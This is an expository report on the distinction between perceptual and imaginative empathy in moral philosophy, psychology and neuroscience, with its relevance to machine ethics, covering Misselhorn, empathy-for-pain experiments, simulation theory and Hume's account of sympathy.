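# Perceptual and Imaginative Empathy in Moral Philosophy and in the Building of Moral Agents

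## The two kinds of empathy

Empathy is feeling what another individual feels because the other feels it. In perceptual empathy, a person perceives signs of someone's feeling, such as a grimace or a sob, and comes to feel the same without trying to. In imaginative empathy, a person comes to share the feeling by imagining the other's situation from the other's point of view. Moral philosophers who trace moral judgement to empathy disagree about which kind it comes from, and some other philosophers think it comes from neither. The question also matters in machine ethics, which aims to build machines whose behaviour takes moral considerations into account. Anyone who hopes that a robot could learn morality through empathy has to know which kind the robot would need.

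*Seeing Others as Ends in Themselves* (2024), by the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, a child touches a hot stove, her face twists with pain, and she snatches back her hand. Someone watching immediately feels a pang of the same pain, without having to think about what burns are like. In the second, a colleague has just lost a person she loves in an accident but has not yet heard. A co-worker who has heard may already feel grief for her, though her face shows no grief to prompt it and she may be making coffee and talking about the weekend. The co-worker comes to feel this grief by thinking about her situation and what it will mean to her.

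Neither example is clear-cut. Misselhorn presents the colleague as a borderline case of empathy in general, because the grief that the co-worker supposedly shares does not exist yet, and she accepts that her definition is vague there. In the stove case, too, an onlooker can wince before the child feels anything. Misselhorn counts typical behaviour, facial expression and the stimulus that predictably produces the feeling among the signs that can set off perceptual empathy, and a small hand moving towards the hot plate is a sign of the last kind.

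The terminology is confusing. The word "empathy" entered English in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*. Before that the usual word was "sympathy", and the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith, on whom much of the later debate draws, used it where a modern author would write "empathy". Modern authors use "sympathy" to mean caring about another's welfare, which this report calls "concern". *The Nature of Empathy*, by Spaulding, Svetlova and Read, lists five current senses of "empathy", including feeling what another feels, feeling bad about another's suffering and understanding what another feels.

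### The pair in machine ethics

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017), a position paper that philosophers and engineers wrote after a week of seminar discussions, briefly distinguishes perceptual from imaginative empathy. It does so when discussing robots that would learn morality through social life, somewhat as children do, instead of following programmed rules. On the paper's account, perceptual empathy occurs when an emotion triggers an equivalent or congruent reaction in the observer, while imaginative empathy requires the observer to take the other's perspective. The paper takes the distinction from a 2006 book by the philosopher Karsten Stueber and cites Misselhorn (2009) for the perceptual kind.

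Almost the same sentences appear in German a year earlier in *Roboterethik* (Sombetzki 2016), a survey of robot ethics. Janina Sombetzki, now Janina Loh, co-wrote the 2017 paper, so the passage probably comes from her. It is unclear whether anyone in machine ethics used the pair before her. Unlike the English version, her German text introduces the two as forms of *Mitgefühl*, a word close to "compassion", and so conflates concern and empathy from the start.

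Stueber wanted to know how people understand other minds, and Misselhorn asked in 2009 why people feel for dolls and robots that they know to be lifeless. Neither was writing about how anyone learns morality, so the definition that reached machine ethics was borrowed from work on other questions, and it lost some of its original wording along the way.

### Belief or perception

Misselhorn (2009), in *Empathy with Inanimate Objects and the Uncanny Valley*, starts from two definitions by other authors. Let S be the observer, O the other person and E an emotion. For the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Wilson, writing in 1998, S empathises with O if and only if:

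- O has the emotion E;
- S believes that O has it;
- as a result, S feels E for O.

In 2007, the philosopher Heidi Maibom proposed a condition that does not require the belief. It is enough that S perceives O doing something, such as smiling or crying, and that this perception causes S to feel E for O.

Misselhorn argues that the belief requirement is too strong even for ordinary cases between people. Someone who sees a stranger in tears can feel sad before, or just as, they form the belief that the stranger is sad. Children respond to the feelings of others before they can form beliefs about those feelings. Putting on a facial expression can also bring on the matching emotion without any belief, as when smiling cheers a person up.

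The stranger in tears is a good counterexample, since an adult can clearly tell whose sadness it is. The argument from children is weaker, because a defender of Sober and Wilson could answer that a small child who cries when someone else cries has caught the feeling without empathising. Smiling oneself into a good mood shows that a facial expression can produce a feeling without a belief, which makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't involve anyone else's feeling.

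In the opening cases, Sober and Wilson's definition excludes the grief for the colleague, who does not yet grieve, and it excludes the onlooker at the stove if his pang comes before his belief. Maibom's condition includes the onlooker. It leaves the colleague's case open because it states only what is sufficient for empathy, not what is necessary. Misselhorn adds it to Sober and Wilson's definition as a second form of empathy rather than replacing their definition.

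The contrast between belief and perception, though, differs from the contrast between imaginative and perceptual empathy. A person can learn from a letter that a friend is miserable, believe it and feel miserable for him without imagining his situation. Misselhorn draws the contrast with imagination more explicitly in the companion essay of the same year, *Empathy and Dyspathy with Androids*. On her own definition of perception-based empathy, S perceives O as undergoing E, and the perception makes S feel E for O. She contrasts this with accounts on which S imagines being in O's situation and simulates O's thoughts and experiences, using his own mind as a model of O's.

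### Three conditions

By 2024 Misselhorn had a stricter definition, which covers both kinds. Empathy is a representation of another individual's feeling that meets three conditions.

The first condition, congruence, requires the observer to have the same type of feeling as the other, though the two feelings need not match in every nuance. "Feeling" here includes moods and plain pleasure or displeasure as well as emotions such as anger. The second, asymmetry, requires that the observer have the feeling only because the other has it, and that it suit the other's situation better than the observer's own. The third, other-awareness, requires the observer to be aware, at least in a rudimentary way, that the feeling is the other's.

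She tests the definition on four neighbouring phenomena. The table gives her verdicts, with "concern" for what she calls sympathy.

| | Congruence | Asymmetry | Other-awareness | Her example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | yes | yes | yes | pain at the sight of a child burning its hand |
| Emotional contagion | yes | yes | no | children who start crying because another child cries in pain |
| Shared feeling | yes | no | not necessarily | two parents proud of their child's progress |
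| Concern | no | no | no | worry about a friend who happily plans to give a guru her whole fortune |
| Rational understanding | no | does not arise | trivially yes | inferring a person's feeling from behaviour |

Concern fails the condition that the observer takes *the feeling* to be the other's. An observer who worries about an enthusiastic friend knows that the friend is another person, but the worry is the observer's own, and the friend does not share it. Rational understanding meets this condition, since the feeling in question belongs to the other by definition, but the person who works it out has no matching feeling.

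According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Martin Hoffman does not require strict congruence, only that the observer's feeling fit the other's situation better than the observer's own. His definition covers an adult who is sad at the sight of a child playing happily, when the child does not know that doctors have found it to be seriously ill. Their feelings differ, but the adult's sadness is what the child would feel if it understood its situation. The grief for the colleague is a straightforward case of empathy on Hoffman's definition, but a borderline one under strict congruence. Since imagination often concerns feelings that the other does not have yet, a demand for exact matching is harder for imaginative empathy to meet than for perceptual empathy.

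Philosophers also disagree about what the shared feeling is about. Suppose a friend is afraid of a dog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, genuinely sharing the fear means being afraid of the dog too. For Misselhorn, the observer's fear is instead about the friend's fear, which it represents, and the dog only serves to identify which feeling the friend has. This matters for morality because feeling bad about a friend's fear is already a response to the friend, whereas fear of the dog might make the observer run away.

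An observer who runs away for their own sake may be feeling personal distress, another state close to empathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as being upset or alarmed by another's suffering, but only on one's own behalf. Unlike contagion, it does not require the observer to catch the sufferer's feeling. Misselhorn draws the line differently, treating what she calls vicarious distress as a form of contagion.

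### Contagion and perceptual empathy

Emotional contagion counts as empathy under the 2017 definition but not under the 2024 one. Charisi and colleagues require only a congruent reaction triggered by an emotion. A newborn that cries because a nearby baby is crying meets that definition, as does a person in a panicking crowd who takes the panic to be his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies the newborn's cry as contagion, and Misselhorn's third condition excludes it, because the newborn cannot yet distinguish itself from the other baby.

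Charisi and colleagues use looser wording than the two definitions Misselhorn quoted in 2009. In both of those, the observer feels the emotion *for* the other. Charisi and colleagues omit this condition, which the crying newborn hardly meets, since its distress is not clearly for anyone. They also write "reaction" where the earlier texts refer to feeling, so their definition, taken literally, could count even an outward response, such as returning a smile, as perceptual empathy.

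The looser definition is easier to test, because an experimenter can observe a matching reaction, while a dim awareness of whose feeling it is may have no visible sign. It also allows for the way these reactions mix in real life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funeral for a friend's child, where a mourner may catch the general sadness, imagine what the parents feel, be sorry for them and also be annoyed about the work waiting at home. But the looser definition is a poor basis for a theory of morality, because a creature that does not know the pain is another's has no reason yet to do anything about the other and could just as well get rid of the pain by leaving the room.

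From here on, "perceptual empathy" means a passive, congruent feeling that arises from perceiving signs of another's feeling, with at least a dim awareness that the feeling is the other's. Catching a feeling without that awareness is emotional contagion. Some authors use a broader definition of perceptual empathy that includes contagion. So when Charisi and colleagues ascribe perceptual empathy to young children and chimpanzees, or say that engineers have built a rudimentary form of it into machines, they are claiming less than they would be under the 2024 definition.

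### Other names for the pair

Several philosophers draw roughly the same line and each has given the two sides different names.

| Author | Through perception | Through imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Charisi and colleagues, Sombetzki | perceptual | imaginative |
| Misselhorn (2024) | basic or perceptual | reenactive or projective |
| Karsten Stueber | basic | reenactive |
| Alvin Goldman | mirroring | reconstructive |
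| Michael Slote | associative | projective |

The paired terms are more alike than the concepts they name. Stueber's basic empathy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, covers feelings but also lets an observer see a moving arm as a person reaching for a cup. His reenactive empathy means recreating another person's thoughts and reasons for acting, which a historian could do with a long-dead general without feeling much. Goldman distinguishes two mechanisms, automatic mirroring and deliberate reconstruction. Slote is interested in the moral use of empathy. An argument about one author's pair may therefore not apply to another's.

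Imaginative empathy can itself mean two things. The co-worker can imagine how he himself would feel if he had lost someone, or how his colleague will feel, given her character and her history with the dead person. Psychologists call these imagine-self and imagine-other. Only imagine-other takes up her point of view, and the two could lead to different feelings if, for example, she had long been estranged from the person who died.

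The word "perceptual" also has a different use in phenomenology, the tradition founded by Edmund Husserl that studies experience as the subject lives it. Phenomenologists hold that one can see anger directly in an angry face. Max Scheler and, more recently, Dan Zahavi describe this as a special kind of perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they deny that the observer has to recreate the other's state in himself. Perceptual empathy as used here does involve a matching feeling, so a phenomenologist could accept direct perception of anger and still doubt that perceptual empathy is common.

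### Affective and cognitive empathy

Psychologists more often divide empathy into affective empathy, which is sharing a feeling, and cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone feels or thinks. This division sorts empathy by what the observer ends up feeling or knowing, whereas the division into perceptual and imaginative empathy sorts it by how the observer got there. Affective empathy therefore shouldn't be equated with perceptual empathy, or cognitive with imaginative. The two divisions are easy to confuse, especially because Misselhorn calls reenactive empathy the cognitively more demanding of her two types.

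All four combinations occur. The onlooker at the stove shares a feeling through perception. A doctor may gain knowledge through perception by seeing pain in a patient's face, yet feel nothing. The co-worker who grieves for his colleague shares, or anticipates, a feeling through imagination. A negotiator who pictures himself in his opponent's position to work out what the opponent fears gains knowledge through imagination, and he may stay calm throughout.

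The vocabulary can be misleading. In *Empathy*, Genzer, Ben Adiva and Perry (2023) define cognitive empathy as the ability to recognise and understand others' emotional states accurately, and they describe cognitive and affective empathy as two complementary "perceptual routes". They therefore use "perceptual" for both halves of the psychologists' division.

Cognitive empathy is also broader, since it usually covers knowledge of another's mind however one comes by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who knows that a woman is sad because he knows that she has been diagnosed with depression and what depression is generally like. He has neither perceived her sadness nor imagined himself in her place. This is the rational understanding listed in the table above, and the encyclopedia questions whether "empathy" is a good name for it. Because cognitive empathy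 can include such knowledge, a score on a test of it is by itself weak evidence of a person's capacity for imaginative empathy.

### Imaginative perception

Misselhorn's term "imaginative perception", introduced in 2009, can also cause confusion because it sounds like a blend of the two kinds of empathy but means something else. She was trying to explain why people respond emotionally to things that have no feelings. In one experiment she cites, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, participants gave electric shocks to a virtual character. They knew that neither the character nor the shocks were real, but among those who saw and heard the character, bodily responses, behaviour and reported feelings still tended to be those of someone dealing with a real person.

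A belief-based definition rules this out as empathy, and Maibom's condition does not fit either, because a doll's painted mouth does not literally express happiness. Misselhorn's solution is that the doll's face shares some features with a human face, and these features trigger the concept of a human face in the observer. The observer does not apply the concept, and she still sees a doll and knows that it is one. But the triggered concept changes how the seeing feels, so that seeing the doll smile feels to some extent like seeing a person smile, and this experience produces the emotion that a human smile would produce. The effect is stronger the more human features the object has, and the more typical and striking they are. Misselhorn compares it to Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, in which Scottie dresses Judy up as the dead Madeleine so that looking at Judy will feel like looking at Madeleine.

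Misselhorn presents empathy with inanimate objects as a variant of perception-based empathy, because the imagination works involuntarily and within perception. It differs from ordinary perceptual empathy because the object has no feeling to share. The observer does not need to take up another's point of view, and does not pretend anything, as a child does when holding a banana to its ear as a telephone. Taken strictly, Misselhorn's own 2024 conditions would exclude this case, because congruence and asymmetry both presuppose that the other feels something.

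Misselhorn's account also predicts when empathy with robots should break down. As an observer keeps looking at a very lifelike robot, the concept of a human being almost fully applies, fails, and is triggered again. Misselhorn thinks that this rapid alternation, in which something seems alive and then suddenly dead, produces the eeriness that the roboticist Masahiro Mori called the uncanny valley. She leaves this for experiments to confirm. Even if they do, imaginative perception explains only how people come to feel for machines, and a machine that evokes such feelings may have no empathy of either kind.

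## How each kind works in the mind and brain

Theories of perceptual empathy differ over how seeing a child burn her hand makes an onlooker feel a pang of the same pain. On one account, his body begins to copy hers, and the copying causes the feeling. On another, seeing her pain triggers some of the brain activity that his own pain would cause, an effect researchers call neural resonance.

The German philosopher Theodor Lipps, whose *Einfühlung* Titchener had in mind when he coined "empathy", held the first view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lipps thought people who see an angry face instinctively tend to imitate it. The tendency may not show on their own faces, but it gives them bodily sensations like those of the angry person, along with some of the anger. Because they don't notice the tendency, they seem to see the anger directly in the other person's face.

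The psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal proposed a version of the second view in 2002. According to the summary in *Two systems for empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, 2009), perceiving a behaviour automatically activates the observer's own representation of it, and activity then spreads to the motor areas of the brain, which prepare a response. The two views are compatible, since resonance could start the mimicry.

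Neither view explains how the onlooker knows that the pain is the child's. A matching process by itself produces only emotional contagion, so perceptual empathy also requires a way to track whose feeling it is.

### What mirror neurons establish

Defenders of resonance often cite mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an individual performs an action and when it watches another perform the same action. Researchers discovered them in F5, a frontal area of the monkey brain. In humans, the evidence comes largely from imaging, which shows that many of the same areas respond when a person performs an action and when they observe it. Having an emotion and recognising it in someone else's face also involve overlapping brain areas.

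This overlap is well documented, but its function is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Gergely Csibra and Gregory Hickok think resonance depends on already understanding the other person and doesn't produce that understanding. An observer's brain might first identify a movement as reaching for a cup, and only then activate the matching motor plan. The match is also never complete. The neuroscientist Jean Decety argues that when people watch someone in pain, their brain response reflects danger and the urge to withdraw, not what the pain feels like.

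The response isn't purely automatic either. It varies with how close the observer feels to the sufferer, and whether he sees the pain as a deserved punishment or a necessary part of medical treatment. And a mirrored arm movement needn't involve any feeling. Mirror neurons therefore make resonance plausible as a first step in perceptual empathy, but they don't show that the observer shares a feeling.

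### Do people share pain?

Pain is a better test, because it is clearly a feeling and experimenters can produce it at will. In an influential early experiment, Singer and colleagues (*Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, 2004) scanned volunteers while they either received a painful stimulus or saw a signal that a loved one in the same room was receiving a similar one. Two regions linked to the unpleasantness of pain, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, responded in both situations, and the response was stronger in volunteers with higher empathy scores. The areas that register the bodily side of pain, such as its location, responded only to the volunteers' own pain.

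Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not its sensory quality. However, the volunteers learned of their partners' pain from a signal, not from a grimace or a cry. They may well have imagined what their partners felt, so the experiment does not isolate perceptual empathy.

Activity in the same region also does not necessarily mean the same feeling. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, point out that in a collection of over 3,500 imaging studies, these two regions were among the most frequently active in tasks of every sort. They therefore looked at fine-grained patterns of activity across the whole brain. In their main study, 28 people felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on a forearm or foot, looked at pictures of injured hands and feet, and rated the intensity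 of the pain each time. For people's own pain, the researchers used a pattern that earlier work had shown to track it. For others' pain, they derived a new pattern from the ratings and always tested it on a person whose data they had left out. The table shows how often each pattern correctly distinguished high from low pain. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| | Own pain | Others' pain |
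|---|---|---|
| Pattern for own pain | 100% | 32% |
| Pattern for others' pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% differs reliably from guessing. The two patterns did not resemble each other even within the insula and the cingulate. The pattern for others' pain instead involved regions that people use to think about other minds.

This is strong evidence against the idea that seeing an injury reactivates one's own pain, but it is weaker evidence about perceptual empathy, because Krishnan and colleagues asked participants to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. Since they were using imagination, activity in brain regions for thinking about minds is unsurprising. In a smaller study of 15 people who only watched, the pattern for own pain again responded more to real shocks than to observed pain. The pattern for others' pain responded more to observed pain on average, but it classified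 only 73% of participants correctly, which was not statistically reliable.

In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) tested whether dulling a person's own pain also dulls their empathy for pain, as it should if empathy for pain uses the processes behind one's own pain. Of 102 participants, 49 received an inactive treatment that the experimenters presented as a strong painkiller. All the participants then received electric shocks and watched another person in the scanner room receive them.

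The placebo group rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the control group did. They also rated the other person's pain 0.52 lower and the unpleasantness of watching it 0.44 lower. Activity in the insula and cingulate was 0.46 lower for their own pain and 0.40 lower for the other person's. In a second experiment, without scans, 50 people received the placebo painkiller and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. The naltrexone group's ratings on all three questions were 0.62 to 0.70 standard deviations higher than the other half's, so the drug seemed to cancel the placebo's effect on both pain and empathy.

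Later results are mixed. A placebo works partly through expectations, which could have directly influenced the ratings of the other person's pain. To avoid this, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, and described both as aids to the scan. Based on the opioid explanation, they predicted that naltrexone would increase pain and empathy. Instead, it lowered both the participants' own pain and their discomfort at the other person's pain, so the two again changed together, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. Ratings of how much the other person was suffering did not change reliably, and a technical fault made the scans unusable.

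Braunstein and colleagues also note that the placebo studies behind their hypothesis all came from their own laboratory in Vienna. A later study from that laboratory, *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), compared 45 people on a placebo painkiller with 45 controls and did not replicate the difference in empathy. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), from a Beijing group, did find a placebo effect with pictures of pain, but located it in the posterior insula, which in the 2004 experiment had responded only to the volunteers' own pain.

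The pattern analysis is compatible with the placebo experiments if people share something less specific than pain. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes the proposal that the common brain responses reflect arousal or negative feeling in general. A placebo could reduce these both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain, even if the patterns specific to pain differ. The onlooker at the stove would then share the child's distress but not the burning pain in her hand. This could still count as empathy on Misselhorn's definition, since she includes plain displeasure among the feelings two people can share.

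### Imagination as simulation

A co-worker can grieve for a bereaved colleague who has not yet heard of the death. The colleague shows no grief for the co-worker to resonate with. Simulation theorists such as Alvin Goldman, developing an idea found in Adam Smith, hold that in cases like this a person uses his own mind as a model of the other's.

The co-worker begins by pretending that he is in his colleague's circumstances and has lost this person, with her memories and her plans for the coming year. He then lets his own emotions and reasoning respond to the pretence. They run "offline", meaning that they are disconnected from action, so he doesn't telephone her relatives. He also has to screen out whatever is true of him but not of her, for instance that he never liked the person who died. Finally, he ascribes the resulting feelings and thoughts to her.

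The placebo experiment is an example of how the screening can fail. The experimenters had told participants that the other person's pain was unchanged. Suppose a participant in the placebo group tries to judge how much a shock hurts that person. She imagines the shock, and her own dulled responses produce a mild pain. She ought to correct for the treatment, which the other person has not had. The group's lower ratings suggest that people did not correct enough. Claus Lamm, one of the researchers, drew a similar conclusion in the University of Vienna's *Reducing our own pain is also reducing empathy for pain in others*. He thinks empathy can go wrong because "we judge the feelings of others based on our own perspective".

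### Simulation or theory?

The participant's mistake could also have come from a generalisation. Having felt several shocks herself, she may have concluded that shocks of this strength hurt only a little, and assumed the same was true for the other person. According to the rival account, called theory theory, people understand each other by drawing inferences from everyday psychological knowledge. The co-worker knows that people grieve when someone they love dies, and that his colleague loved the person who died, so he infers that she will grieve. He may then feel grief for her, but he didn't need to imagine her situation to work out what she would feel.

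Some philosophers object that simulation is itself a way of using a theory. One reason is that simulating someone requires prior knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Winch gave the example of medieval knights, whose way of thinking depended on a culture very different from ours. A historian who doesn't know that culture cannot put himself in a knight's place. Another reason is that people's emotional responses follow regular patterns, and a mind that produces these responses could be said to already contain a theory of the patterns, even if the person cannot state it.

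The second reason seems to prove too much. A model aeroplane in a wind tunnel obeys the laws of airflow, so engineers can use it to predict how a real aeroplane will behave without working out those laws for the case at hand. It does not follow that the model contains a theory of aerodynamics. The first reason is better, but it applies only to the circumstances that a person feeds into the simulation and to the screening, not to the responses in between. The most plausible account is therefore a mixed one, in which people use knowledge to set up the simulation and correct its results.

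Karsten Stueber gives another argument that theory alone is not enough. A belief or desire counts as a reason for acting only in light of the person's other beliefs and desires, and nobody has found a general way to specify which of these matter in a given situation. Stueber thinks people can tell only by thinking the situation through themselves, as if from the other's position. His argument concerns reasons, but it is less clear that it extends to simple feelings such as fear.

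### Experiences one has never had

A simulation can produce only responses that the imaginer's own mind is capable of. Thomas Nagel argued that humans cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat, because they lack the bodily equipment for a bat's experiences. Frank Jackson imagined a neuroscientist named Mary who has grown up in a black-and-white room and so doesn't know what it is like to see red. Laurie Paul has argued that people without children cannot know what being a parent would be like for them. Beliefs are easier to imagine than experiences, since anyone can pretend to believe that the earth is flat.

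The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this kind of understanding comes in degrees. Someone without children has probably been exhausted, and frightened for someone she loves. She can combine these experiences in imagination and correct the result by listening to parents. This method helps less with simple sensations, because Mary could not get the experience of red by combining greys.

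Pain may be another such sensation, but evidence from people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which they never feel it, makes this less certain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in physicians, describes a study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues in which people with this condition watched others in pain. The review reports that their anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex responded, as they did in the control group. The observers with the condition had no past pain to revive, so they may have been responding to danger or distress, both of which they know from experience. If so, activity in these regions doesn't prove that other people share the pain they observe either.

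### Seeing feelings directly

Phenomenologists such as Scheler and Zahavi think that people see feelings directly. They reject the assumption that an observer perceives only bodily movements and has to infer the mind behind them. An old philosophical argument makes this assumption explicit: when I groan, it is because I am in pain; this man is groaning; so he is probably in pain too. Lipps objected that a person who knew only his own pain could not even conceive of someone else's, and so could not draw the conclusion.

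Scheler and Edith Stein found this objection convincing but thought Lipps's own theory was no better. If the sight of an angry face makes an observer angry, that explains his own anger but not how he perceives someone else's. Scheler answered that people typically express their feelings in faces, gestures and tones of voice, where others can perceive them. For more complicated cases, Shaun Gallagher suggests that people fit what someone does into a familiar story. The co-worker, for example, knows how bereavement usually goes and where his colleague is in that story.

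This convincingly describes what it is like to see an angry face. But it doesn't rule out resonance, because Lipps predicted the same experience. His observer is unaware of imitating the face, so he too seems to see anger in it. Direct perception also cannot explain the co-worker's grief for his colleague, whose face shows none. A story about bereavement is better at explaining how he knows that she will grieve than why he grieves himself. The phenomenologists' stronger objection is that a matching feeling does not by itself make anyone aware of another person.

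### Two systems or layers of one

If both resonance and simulation occur, they could be separate capacities, or simulation could depend on resonance. De Waal defended the second possibility, comparing empathy to a Russian doll. The innermost doll is the matching mechanism that he and Preston had described. Concern and perspective-taking are outer dolls, which evolved later and still depend on the core. *The Neural Bases for Empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, 2012) cites de Waal's suggestion that emotional contagion evolved first among these systems. Researchers have found contagion in rodents and birds, whereas perspective-taking seems to occur only in more recently evolved mammals such as great apes.

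Brain injuries can be used to test the model. If the outer layers need the core, damage to the core should affect them too. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues compared 34 healthy people with three groups of patients. Eleven patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, an area on the side of the frontal lobe that researchers regard as part of the human mirror system. The other eleven had damage further back in the brain.

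All participants filled in an empathy questionnaire, identified emotions from photographs of eyes, and answered questions about stories in which one character has a false belief about what another thinks. The patients with ventromedial damage did worse on the stories and on the questionnaire's perspective-taking questions, but recognised emotions normally. Those with inferior frontal damage showed the reverse pattern. The researchers concluded that emotional and cognitive empathy are separate systems.

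Only the eight patients with inferior frontal damage count against the Russian doll model, since under it a patient can lose an outer layer and keep the core. De Waal could also reply that perspective-taking needs the core to develop, but not afterwards. These patients were about 33 on average and had been injured about seven years earlier, so most had probably learned to take others' perspectives long before the injury.

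The measures are also a problem. The questionnaire score for emotional empathy averaged concern and personal distress, neither of which is the same as sharing a feeling. The questionnaire scales were also only weakly related to the tasks that the researchers grouped with them. The correlation was 0.20 between perspective-taking and the false-belief stories, and 0.02 between concern and recognising emotions. The researchers warn that the groups were small, that some injuries may have been more widespread than the scans showed, and that two processes that can work separately may still normally work together.

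Later evidence makes the division look less clear. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which patients with ventromedial damage had trouble recognising emotions in faces and voices and showed weaker bodily arousal at pictures of people in pain. The patients in the 2009 study did not have these deficits on the emotional side. *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors* (2025) includes a study of 27 stroke patients that linked the loss of affective empathy to the temporal pole and the anterior insula, not to the inferior frontal gyrus.

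Scheffer and colleagues also tested whether patients with ventromedial damage are simply unwilling to empathise. Thirteen such patients repeatedly chose between focusing on the feelings of a refugee child in a photograph and describing the child's appearance. They chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people, so their difficulties probably don't come from a lack of willingness, at least in the laboratory. A companion study, *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026), compared people's choices on this task with their choices on a second task, where they could opt to judge another person's emotional reaction. The two were uncorrelated (r = 0.01), so willingness to share feelings and willingness to take another's perspective seem to vary independently, though this is little evidence about whether the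 abilities do.

All these studies divide empathy into affective and cognitive, so they bear only indirectly on the perceptual and imaginative kinds. *Double dissociation of neural responses* (Sessa, Meconi and Han, 2014) is more directly relevant, since it reports that perceptual and cognitive information about another's pain affect separate brain responses. Zaki (2011), however, argues that researchers have exaggerated the separation by using tasks designed to engage one system at a time, and that with more lifelike material the two are active together and influence each other. The onlooker at the stove sees the child's face and also knows what it is like to touch a hot plate, which could engage both systems.

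## The view that moral judgement grows from perceptual empathy

Some philosophers think people make moral judgements because the feelings of others affect them. David Hume's classic account, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), starts with how a feeling passes from one person to another. His explanation in the section *Of the love of fame* relies on a distinction between impressions, which are sensations and feelings as a person has them, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions in thought. The pain of a burn is an impression, and the thought of that pain is an idea. Hume thinks the two differ only in force and vividness, so an idea that becomes vivid enough turns into an impression.

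Suppose a man sees his friend crying. Her tears give him an idea of her sadness, but he does not yet feel it. In Hume's view, he is always aware of himself, and this awareness is livelier than anything else in his mind. Whatever he connects with himself takes on some of that liveliness. He and his friend are both human, she is standing nearby, and he knows her well. These connections enliven his idea of her sadness until he feels sad too. Hume compares this to how people make an illness real by constantly thinking about it.

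If Hume is right, people should share the feelings of those who are near or related to them more strongly. As support, he observes that people from good families who lose their money often leave home and take menial work among strangers. Both the strangers and their relatives back home may look down on them, but contempt hurts most when it comes from relatives who live nearby.

### Inference and contagion

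In some places Hume seems to describe resonance. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he compares people to strings wound to the same tension, where the motion of one sets the others moving. But he immediately adds that nobody perceives another person's passion directly. People perceive only its causes and effects: "From these we infer the passion". His example of inferring from causes is a surgical operation, where the sight of the instruments and the heated irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

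Because of this inference, Hume's account involves more than contagion. His observer starts with the idea of a passion that belongs to someone else, a difference that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* treats as crucial. But Hume uses "sympathy" inconsistently. He also writes of a good-natured man who instantly takes on the mood of his company, which sounds like contagion. The encyclopedia distinguishes four meanings of the word in his work, including contagion and benevolence.

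Hume's account fits the definition of perceptual empathy used here, rather than imaginative empathy, even though it involves an inference. The inference can be so quick that the person making it does not notice it, and he does not have to set out to imagine the other's situation. His feeling arises passively from signs of the other's emotion, and he knows whose feeling it is. Among the definitions that Misselhorn compared in 2009, Hume's account is closer to Sober and Wilson's, which requires a belief about the other's emotion, than to Maibom's, which requires only a perception.

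### The general point of view

Hume uses sympathy to explain why people approve of traits that don't benefit them. He defines a virtue as a character trait that pleases people when they contemplate it, and a vice as one that displeases them. In his view, single actions matter only as signs of a lasting character. A stranger's generosity pleases an observer who gains nothing from it because the observer shares the pleasure of the person it benefits.

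Hume then raises an objection to his own theory. People sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners, yet they esteem a virtue in China as highly as the same virtue in England. Since their esteem doesn't vary with their sympathy, the objection goes, it can't come from sympathy.

His answer is that people correct for their position. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes it has become less beautiful. In the same way, a man may love his hard-working servant more than Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without ranking the servant's character higher. He knows he would admire Brutus more if Brutus were equally close to him. Without such corrections people would constantly contradict one another, so they adopt "steady and general points of view". To do this, they set aside their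 own interests and sympathise with the person whose character they are judging and with the people who deal with him.

Hume admits that the correction does not always change what people feel. Some feelings are stubborn, and people may correct only their language. The resulting judgement also need not move anyone to act. A visitor may dislike a badly planned house because it is inconvenient for the owner, but still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

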